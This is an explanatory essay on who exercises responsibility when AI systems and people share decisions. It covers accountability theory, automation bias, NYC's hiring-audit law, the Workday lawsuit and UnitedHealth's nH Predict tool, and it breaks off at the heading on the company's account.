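# Who exercises responsibility when AI systems and people share a decision

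## What a hand-off is, and what responsibility means there

Organisations increasingly reach decisions through decision chains, in which AI systems and people each do part of the work. For example, a system scores a job applicant, drafts a letter or flags a payment. An employee then checks the output and approves, changes or refuses it, and someone may later have to defend the result. A hand-off is any point in the chain where an output, a task or control passes between an AI system and a person, in either direction. Handovers are much older than AI. Uppsala University's *New publication on handovers in human-computer interaction* (2025) mentions both the nurse who passes on information at the end of a shift and the self-driving car that returns control to its driver.

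In an invented case, a company uses software that compares incoming invoices with past payments and estimates how likely each is to be fraudulent. An invoice from a small supplier gets a score of 91 out of 100. A clerk sees the score and a one-line reason, "bank details changed", and clicks to confirm. That evening a manager signs a batch of forty confirmed cases. The supplier, who had moved to another bank, goes unpaid for two months.

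Asking who was responsible combines four questions. Who had the duty? Company policy tells clerks to check flagged invoices and managers to approve every refusal to pay, so both did. Who could have changed the outcome? The clerk could have by phoning the supplier, if the job left time for it. The manager could have in principle, and so could the finance director, who had set the software to flag everything above 80 and never saw this invoice. Who must explain the decision? The supplier's complaint goes to an employee who took no part in it and can see only the words "suspected fraud" on a screen. Who bears the consequences? The supplier does immediately, and the clerk, whose name is recorded beside the confirmation, may later.

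Assigned responsibility is a duty that a law, policy or job description gives to a named role before anything happens. Exercised responsibility is what a person did with that duty: examining the case, changing it, refusing, passing it upward or explaining it. Answerability is the obligation to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A company can prove with a document that it assigned a duty, but it is harder to prove that someone exercised it. A clerk who spent ten minutes on the file and agreed with the software leaves the same click in the log as a clerk who looked at nothing. An override, a decision to depart from the system's recommendation, at least shows that somebody made a choice, though it may have been a bad one. A review is nominal when the rules require a person's approval but that approval has little chance of changing the outcome.

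### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely supplying information. The forum need not impose any, though, and they need not be formal. An ombudsman with no power to punish can still qualify as a forum, since others may act on the findings.

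The definition excludes transparency and control, which people often take for accountability. Publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. Control is broader than accountability, because an order or a bonus can steer a clerk's behaviour without the clerk ever having to justify a decision. Under this definition, the unpaid supplier is a weak forum because it can ask questions but has little power over the company short of going to court. An internal auditor is a stronger forum. The clerk may also face several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor might ask whether the clerk followed the procedure, a manager how many cases the clerk cleared, and a court whether the company had grounds to withhold the money.

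Papers use the word "answerability" differently. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it only for the step of giving reasons and treats debate and consequences as further steps. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, divide answerability into the actor's capacity and willingness to give reasons and the other party's entitlement to demand them. The division is useful because either part can fail without the other. Their example is a personnel officer who rates applicants with software that scans CVs. Management encourages its use in every case, the officer has had poor training, and time is short. Asked to explain a rejection, the officer can truthfully reply that the rating seemed the fairest and most accurate method available. But the officer did not know that the software was unsuitable for that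 kind of post, so the answer, though sincere, should not satisfy anyone. The rejected applicant also has no right to question the managers who set the deadlines and provided the poor training, so the people who could give better answers do not have to.

### Many hands

Political theorists discussed the difficulty of identifying who is responsible in a large organisation well before AI. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, which are to place responsibility on whoever is at the top or to spread it over the whole group. He argued that both distort the notion of responsibility by separating it from what each person did.

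Thompson preferred personal responsibility, which rests on a causal test, whether the official's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and a volitional test, whether the official acted knowingly and without compulsion. Each test has matching excuses, and the people in the invoice case could use them all. The clerk can plead that the manager would have refused payment anyway, that nobody mentioned the supplier's change of bank, or that the job consists of clearing flags. *Restoring Responsibility*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Thompson's later book, describes how he would weigh such pleas against what an average official could have accomplished in the same circumstances. Most of the responsibility then falls on those who designed the institution, but some stays with the junior staff. This standard demands a lot of evidence about a hand-off, because anyone judging the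 person must first know the circumstances, such as the caseload and the information on the screen.

Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can deal with many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids the search for individuals. It can start with the highest official and let blame pass down the chain of command. It can pick any member to answer for all, which Bovens thinks is defensible only in special settings such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is the fairest approach but takes the most work. A supplier who sues the company is using the first approach, and may win the money without anyone learning whether the clerk read the file.

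Braham and van Hees distinguish two problems that can remain even after a careful inquiry. One is a responsibility void, where several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. The other is fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The invoice case looks fragmented, because the finance director is responsible for the low threshold, the clerk for not making a call, and the manager for not reading a batch. Calling it a void would require showing that each of them had a good excuse. Organisations may be tempted to claim a void when it is merely tedious to work out who is responsible for what.

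### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, it can be hard to blame any of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame can instead fall on one person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology.

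Her most detailed case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not reach the tank because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

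Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that coverage focused only on them left out what the plant's managers and designers had done. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also directed workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. The designers had built a control room that gave operators false information.

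The idea is easy to overuse, since anyone who is blamed can claim to be a crumple zone. Elish's definition depends on a mismatch between blame and control, so the claim needs evidence about what the person could see and do. If the clerk had an hour to spare and the supplier's letter about its new bank was on the desk, a reprimand would be fair.

### What changes when a machine takes over a step

Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum use "handoff" in a related sense, to mean replacing one kind of component in a system with another, such as a person with an AI system, rather than a moment in the daily running of the chain. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020), they argue against the assumption that two components with the same function are interchangeable. A new component may do the same job and still change the ethics and politics of the whole system,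 because it acts on its surroundings differently.

Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, list the five elements an analyst using the model should examine: the function of the system and its parts, the components (human or technical), how they connect, the mode in which one acts on another, and the trigger for the change. Mulligan and Nissenbaum had themselves applied the model to mobile phone locks. Passcodes and later biometric checks both control access, but each change shifted the roles of developers and users and the threats to privacy.

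Abdu and colleagues apply the model to the 2020 United States census. The Census Bureau must keep individual answers confidential, and its statisticians used to do so by methods such as suppressing records or swapping them between places. For 2020 the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical technique that adds random noise to the data. A setting called epsilon controls the amount of noise, and a smaller epsilon gives more privacy but less accurate figures. The function, confidentiality, stayed the same on paper, but computer scientists joined the work and the Bureau stopped publishing the population of each census block exactly as counted. Voting-rights advocates, local governments and others depend on accurate counts, so setting epsilon, which looks like engineering, is also a decision about how much accuracy they should give up.

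In the invoice company, an experienced clerk may once have read every invoice and phoned suppliers when something looked odd. When software took over spotting fraud, the phone calls, which nobody had listed as part of that job, stopped. A number in a settings menu replaced the clerk's judgement of how much suspicion justifies withholding someone's money. The clerk's title and written duties may not have changed.

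### Whether a reviewer makes a difference

The common remedy for such worries is to require a person to review the system's output. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows that it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid and some without. On the monitoring task, people with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even though fully reliable instruments showed otherwise. Automation bias, as defined here, requires that contrary evidence be available. A clerk who trusts a score because the screen shows nothing else has a different problem, a lack of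 information, and training in scepticism will not help much.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green used evidence of this kind to make a broader argument about 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while the research suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He concluded that requiring oversight may do harm. By promising that a human will make the final decision, an agency can make a faulty tool look legitimate and adopt it even if it could not defend the tool on its merits. When the tool fails, the agency and vendor can blame the human reviewer, who becomes a crumple zone in Elish's sense. Green would have agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight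 works, and then submit both to democratic review.

Defenders of oversight reply that it can work if reviewers have information, time, competence and authority. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues (2024), cited in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), hold that oversight is effective when the overseer understands the system adequately, has the self-control to act on his or her own judgement, has the power to intervene, and has intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. These conditions omit time, but Chiodo and colleagues list insufficient reaction time as one way the surrounding process can fail. They sort failures into five groups, of which only one covers failings of the human reviewer. The other four are the machine, the workflow, the interface, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

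Chiodo and colleagues also use the example of a route planner to show that "a human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. If the planner proposes a single route, the driver can only accept or reject it, which they call trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver completes the decision by choosing one. In a third arrangement, the driver and planner go back and forth over departure times, stops and preferences. This gives the driver the most influence and makes the result easier to explain, but it also makes it harder to tell whose contribution led to a bad outcome. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable.

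The reply limits Green's argument without refuting it. A list of conditions shows that good oversight is conceivable, but whether a given office meets them is a question of fact, and Green's proposal would make the agency prove that it does. Good oversight also takes staff time, which companies often buy such software to save, and a clerk who investigates every flag properly uses up much of the saving. A reviewer's job title doesn't settle how much human involvement counts in law, which courts have had to decide, or what the reviewer adds, which researchers have tried to measure.

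### What model documentation can show

The organisations that build AI systems write much of the public record about them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. The card gives the model's developer and version, its intended uses and users, and its unsuitable uses. It also lists the groups and conditions across which performance may differ, how performance is measured, and the training and test data. It includes ethical considerations, caveats, and test results broken down by group.

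A system card is usually longer and covers a model together with its safeguards. AI laboratories publish one when they release a major model. It typically reports tests of the model's capabilities and dangerous behaviour, specialists' attempts to provoke harmful outputs, the safeguards adopted, and the risks that remain. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), for instance, describes how more than fifty outside experts tested the model before release.

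A model card for the invoice software might give its error rate at each threshold and recommend that trained staff review every flag. The card would be useful because it could show that a threshold of 80 flags many honest suppliers. But the developer writes one card for all customers, usually before they have decided who will review the flags. "Trained staff" describes the intended user, so the card can't show whether this clerk had any training, opened the file or felt free to disagree. Those are facts about the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The evidence for them is in the deployer's logs, rosters and correspondence, and in what the clerk remembers. A longer model card would not supply these facts, because they arise only after the model is in use.

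Even full disclosure may leave nobody answerable for a decision. The Census Bureau's new method allowed it to publish details of its confidentiality system for the first time, and it made a serious effort to explain them. Abdu and colleagues found that this did not bring the accountability and trust the Bureau had hoped for. Outsiders had little say in the underlying value judgments, and they needed experts they trusted to interpret the technical material. In Bovens's terms, the Bureau had supplied information, but there was still no forum able to question and judge its decisions.

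### Seven questions for any hand-off

To find out who exercised responsibility, an investigator has to ask the same things of an insurer, a court or a software company:

- What crosses the hand-off? It may be a bare score, a score with reasons, a finished draft, or an action already under way that someone would have to stop.
- Who receives it? A named person with the file open is in a different position from a shared inbox or a manager with a batch to sign.
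- What do they know? This includes the facts of the case, the system's usual errors, and anything that the system did not take into account.
- How long do they have? Caseload divided into working hours is often better evidence than the time that a policy allows.
- May they refuse? The written power matters, and so does its price, for example where disagreeing takes a written justification and agreeing takes a click.
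- What are they rewarded for? A clerk whose targets count cleared cases has a reason to agree quickly, whatever the training manual recommends.
- Who answers afterwards, and to whom? The person who has to explain may have had no part in the decision, and the person harmed may have no forum to turn to.

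## New York City's hiring law: accountability through published audits

In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which allows employers to use software to screen people for jobs and promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law has applied since July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The paper interprets the law as assuming that job seekers will use the audits to make informed choices, and that employers and vendors will adopt fairer tools because the results are public. Because the law does not regulate what recruiters do with the software's output, it is a fair test of how much accountability published audits can produce on their own.

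### What employers must publish

The law and its implementing rules (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021) give employers and employment agencies three duties. Every year they must obtain an audit from someone who had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and has no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. On their website they must post the date of the audit, the source of its data, the number of applicants, the results for each group and the date they began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which characteristics it will assess. This notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although under the rules employers need not offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one,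 and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The audit uses two statistics. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. That is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

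Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The city's rules illustrate this with figures for a tool that screens CVs, including these:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
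| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Men and women advance at nearly the same rate, but the combined categories show larger gaps. In small groups, one person's result can change the ratio a lot. If one more of the 17 Native American women had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's numbers.

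Many tools score applicants rather than select them. The auditor of such a tool calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. They worked for Holistic AI, which became one of the most common auditors under the law. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.11. Employers choose their own cut-offs, so the published ratio can miss disparities in who is rejected.

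It can also be unclear whose decisions the audit measures. Under the rules, audits count applicants who advance "after use" of a tool, so the count may reflect recruiters' choices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. One company's recruiters might override a skewed tool often enough to raise an impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.85, while another's accept every recommendation from a tool that produces 0.85 by itself. An audit of who advanced would give both companies the same figure, though only the first company's recruiters exercised any responsibility.

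### The employer judges its own hand-off

These duties apply only if the software counts as an "automated employment decision tool". The law defines this as a computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the rules, an employer does this if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for instance by a person. Software that only picks out CVs for interview is covered if the employer uses its output in one of these ways, even if the software doesn't make the final hiring decision.

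The definition thus depends as much on how an employer uses the software as on the software itself. An employer must commission an audit if it gives the score 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each, but not if it uses the same product and weights the three equally. Wright and colleagues note that applicants may therefore encounter the same vendor's tool at two companies and find an audit at only one.

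A score's official weight is also a poor guide to how much it influences recruiters. A company may sincerely describe the score as one factor among several, while its recruiters, who have hundreds of applications to read, rarely interview anyone with a low score. If automation bias has that effect, the score is decisive in practice, but the company may mistakenly consider itself outside the law because a person makes each choice. It would then publish no audit summary. Even employers who do publish one need not state how much weight the score carries, who reviews it or how often reviewers disagree with it.

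The city may have had little choice but to put the duty on employers. Wright and colleagues note that most employers lease these tools, and that the city can regulate employers in its jurisdiction but not vendors based elsewhere. Regulators also commonly give companies some discretion over whether a rule applies to them. That discretion is a serious problem here because the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's conclusion about whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot see the facts behind that conclusion.

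### What researchers found on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The study doesn't show how many of the others broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have completed an audit but not published it, or posted the report where the students didn't find it.

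The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They can count the employers that declare the law applies to them and publish an audit, but they cannot count violations without knowing how each of the other employers uses its software. Each of those employers is either complying with the law or violating it, but the public cannot tell which. This would also make a rise or fall in the number of audits hard to interpret.

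Employers had reasons not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and observe that a discrimination suit can cost far more. An employer who publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to potential plaintiffs. This may help explain why nearly all the ratios the researchers found were above 0.8, since employers with worse results could decide that the law did not cover them or choose not to publish. The explanation is plausible, but the study could not observe those decisions.

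Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. Such software often has automated features but need not rank anyone, so the second figure does not measure how many companies used tools covered by the law.

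In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected earlier, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. None of the low ratios in the larger collection came from a comparison by sex alone.

The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, most had not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change a result. If *s* members of a group advanced out of *a* who applied, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*), assuming that all the unidentified people could belong to it. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 women advanced, adding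 20 people of unknown sex means the women's rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.0.

On that assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the identified ones, the share fell to 28%. So the audits don't prove widespread discrimination, but many are too incomplete to rule it out.

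Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers who use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer posting the audit. About 16% of reports used test data instead of real applicants' records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats applicants.

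### Enforcement, and the law in late 2026

An applicant who suspects a violation can complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

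Those 17 are violations suspected from reading documents, not proven ones. Still, the gap suggests that even the agency responsible for reviewing the published material did not review it competently. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Applicants were no better able to check. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study by Wright and colleagues, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Some employers had published audits, but the forum meant to judge them hardly functioned.

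The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Interviews and demonstrations could matter more than reading audits better, because they let an inspector ask what a recruiter does with a tool's score.

Local Law 144 was still in force in November 2026, when Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) included New York City in its survey of protections. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the agency that enforces the law has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that Commissioner Sam Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to make an inventory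 of their automated employment decision tools. The commissioner could also use his subpoena power to obtain recruiters' instructions and records, which could let the agency test an employer's claim that its tool is only a minor factor. WilmerHale's forecast of tougher enforcement is not evidence that it has begun, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

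Newer state laws rely less on publication. Since January 2026, an Illinois employer commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. A California act that takes effect in July 2027 requires a human in the loop for dismissals and discipline. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* adds that an employer who relies primarily on an automated system for such a decision must give the worker a human contact who can answer questions about it. That would make employers answerable to individual workers in a way that an annual table of ratios does not. But this duty also depends on how much the employer relied on the system, so California may have the same problem as New York, where employers judge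 for themselves how much of the decision they handed over.

### What outsiders can check with a document

Despite these faults, an audit can reveal a disparity between groups that even a perfect account of the workflow would miss. An observer beside a recruiter could record who saw each score, how long they took and whether they ever disagreed with it. But recruiters see one applicant at a time, and rejected applicants see only their own rejection, so none of them can tell that one group advances at 52% and another at 42%. Someone has to count hundreds of decisions by group to find the difference, which even a careful, well-meaning recruiter might never suspect.

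Published counts also let outsiders check the work, which they cannot do with a supervisor's assurance that recruiters take every application seriously. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the stated selection rate did not match the number selected divided by the number of applicants. They also found identical results in audits posted by different employers, and released a dataset of all 116 audits for others to analyse. The Comptroller's staff could contradict the agency because they could read the documents for themselves.

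A model card can serve a similar purpose before a company buys a tool, if it reports errors separately for different groups. It is less certain whether such documentation changes what people do. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI data, models and systems, along with 22 empirical studies. It identified four ways documentation might help: informing the people who use a system, helping teams collaborate on risks, prompting ethical reflection, and encouraging better development practices. Yet only eight of the 37 proposals included evidence about their own implementation. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance and did not try to include every one, so the proportion only roughly indicates how much of the field is untested.

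The empirical studies found that staff often had too little time and too few incentives to write good documentation, that the work did not fit their usual routines, and that people who noticed an ethical problem could not always act on it. Local Law 144 addresses the lack of incentives by threatening a fine, at least for employers who accept that the law applies to them, but a fine does not remove the other obstacles. For example, a recruiter who reads in an audit that a tool disadvantages Black men still needs permission to depart from its ranking.

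Different readers also need different documentation. Winecoff and Bogen observe that technical reports on large models can exceed 50 dense pages, which suits researchers but not most other people, and that a document written to satisfy a regulator may give little guidance to the organisation deploying the system. They also distinguish documentation from transparency, since a company can keep thorough internal records and publish none of them. In hiring, the employer's system may well contain records showing how recruiters used a score, but Local Law 144 does not require anyone to release them.

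### Mobley v. Workday

Plaintiffs can demand such records in a lawsuit. In Mobley v. Workday, filed in federal court in California in 2023, rejected applicants are suing the vendor of the hiring software rather than the companies that turned them down. Derek Mobley says he submitted more than 150 applications through Workday without success and that its tools discriminated against him and others. Workday denies this. In a statement printed in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it said its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control of the process.

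US discrimination law mainly targets employers, so the applicants had to explain why it applies to a software company. In July 2024, the court rejected their argument that Workday is an employment agency but let them proceed with the claim that it acts as the employers' agent. According to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, the court reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday's platform the screening they would traditionally have done themselves. The ruling did not establish that this delegation took place, but it means a vendor may be liable if the applicants can prove that it did.

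The agent theory concerns the same facts as the New York definition, but the incentives are reversed. A New York employer can avoid the audit duty by deciding privately that its recruiters' judgement outweighs the score. In the California case, the applicants have to show that the software did the screening, Workday has an incentive to show that the employers did, and each side can contest the other's account before a judge. Even if Workday is found liable, National Law Review notes that employers may also remain liable.

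Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but kept those of disparate impact, which concern a tool's unequal effects regardless of intent. In May 2025 the court conditionally certified a collective action for age discrimination, which allows other applicants to join. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) reported in June that the judge had again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

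The dispute in late 2026 is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September they asked the court to certify a class covering age, sex, disability and race (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, their main argument is that Workday supplied the same screening technology to all its customers, so the court can decide once for everyone whether it produces unequal outcomes. Workday opposed the request on 10 November, arguing that the workers cannot show that the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

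Workday's objection has some merit, because the same score can eliminate an applicant at one company and go unread at another. But accepting it could leave many applicants without a practical remedy. They might have to show what recruiters at each employer did with the software's output, and the plaintiffs say the case is too expensive and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic.

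## UnitedHealth's nH Predict: from a length-of-stay estimate to a refusal of payment

Workday and the people suing it disagree about whether the software or the employers did the screening. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, is in a similar dispute with patients. They say an algorithm called nH Predict decided when the company would stop paying for their care, while the company says doctors decided. Outsiders have more evidence here than a published audit, because journalists obtained internal performance targets and a federal court has ordered the company to hand over records of how its staff used the tool.

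The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. The dispute is mainly about skilled nursing facilities, where patients go after hospital for daily nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay if the patient needs daily skilled care. A Medicare Advantage insurer can review that need during the stay, and if it refuses to keep paying, the patient must leave partway through treatment or pay for the rest.

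Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict for the health news outlet STAT in 2023. Their four articles, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, draw on internal documents, court files and interviews with former staff. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's plans and other insurers, such as Humana. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

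### From the estimate to the refusal

When a patient enters a nursing facility, a naviHealth case manager types in the diagnosis and other medical problems. (UnitedHealth calls these case managers care coordinators, and most are nurses or therapists.) The case manager also uses on-screen menus to answer questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to reach the toilet. nH Predict compares the answers with a database of about six million earlier patients and produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the estimate was 17 days.

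That figure reflects how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. According to naviHealth, the database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If some of them left early because an insurer stopped paying, the tool would treat their shortened stays as ordinary and predict similar stays for later patients. When STAT investigated, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy, so outsiders could not tell how large this effect was.

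UnitedHealth Group described the next steps in a court filing that relies on declarations from its staff, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The case manager uses the estimate to help set a date for reviewing whether the patient still needs skilled care. On that date, the case manager collects the facility's notes and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a licensed physician. If the medical director finds that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria, the patient receives a notice and payment stops.

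The patient can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions. Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) lists three further levels of appeal: a second review by the same organisation, a hearing before an administrative law judge, and a hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council.

### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

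Frances Walter was 85, lived alone in Wisconsin and was allergic to pain medicine. In 2019 she went into a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder, and nH Predict estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage such stays. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the case is evidence of how naviHealth's staff used the tool but not of any later instructions from UnitedHealth.

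Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate and asserted that Walter had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on the seventeenth day. Medical notes from that month recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

Walter challenged the decision. More than a year later, a federal judge called it "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment, as STAT reported. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

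The assigned responsibility was clear, since a physician had the authority to keep paying and a legal duty to consider the individual patient. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge had ruled that nursing-home patients are entitled to an individual assessment and that Medicare's intermediaries may not refuse care under blanket rules. The medical director in Walter's case gave a reason, but part of it was a number derived from data on other people. Her records do not show how long the doctor spent on the notes, or whether the decision would have been the same without the estimate. The judge in her case did not need to settle either point to find the insurer's grounds inadequate.

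It is suspicious when payment stops on the predicted date, because patients rarely recover exactly when predicted. One such case could be a coincidence. Thousands of cases on or just after the predicted date would be unlikely to be, but they still would not prove that doctors deferred to the tool. Case managers use the estimate to schedule reviews, so refusals would cluster around that date even if every doctor judged independently. A better test would be how often reviewers on that date approved more days of care, and whether their decisions depended on the patient's condition.

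### The company's account

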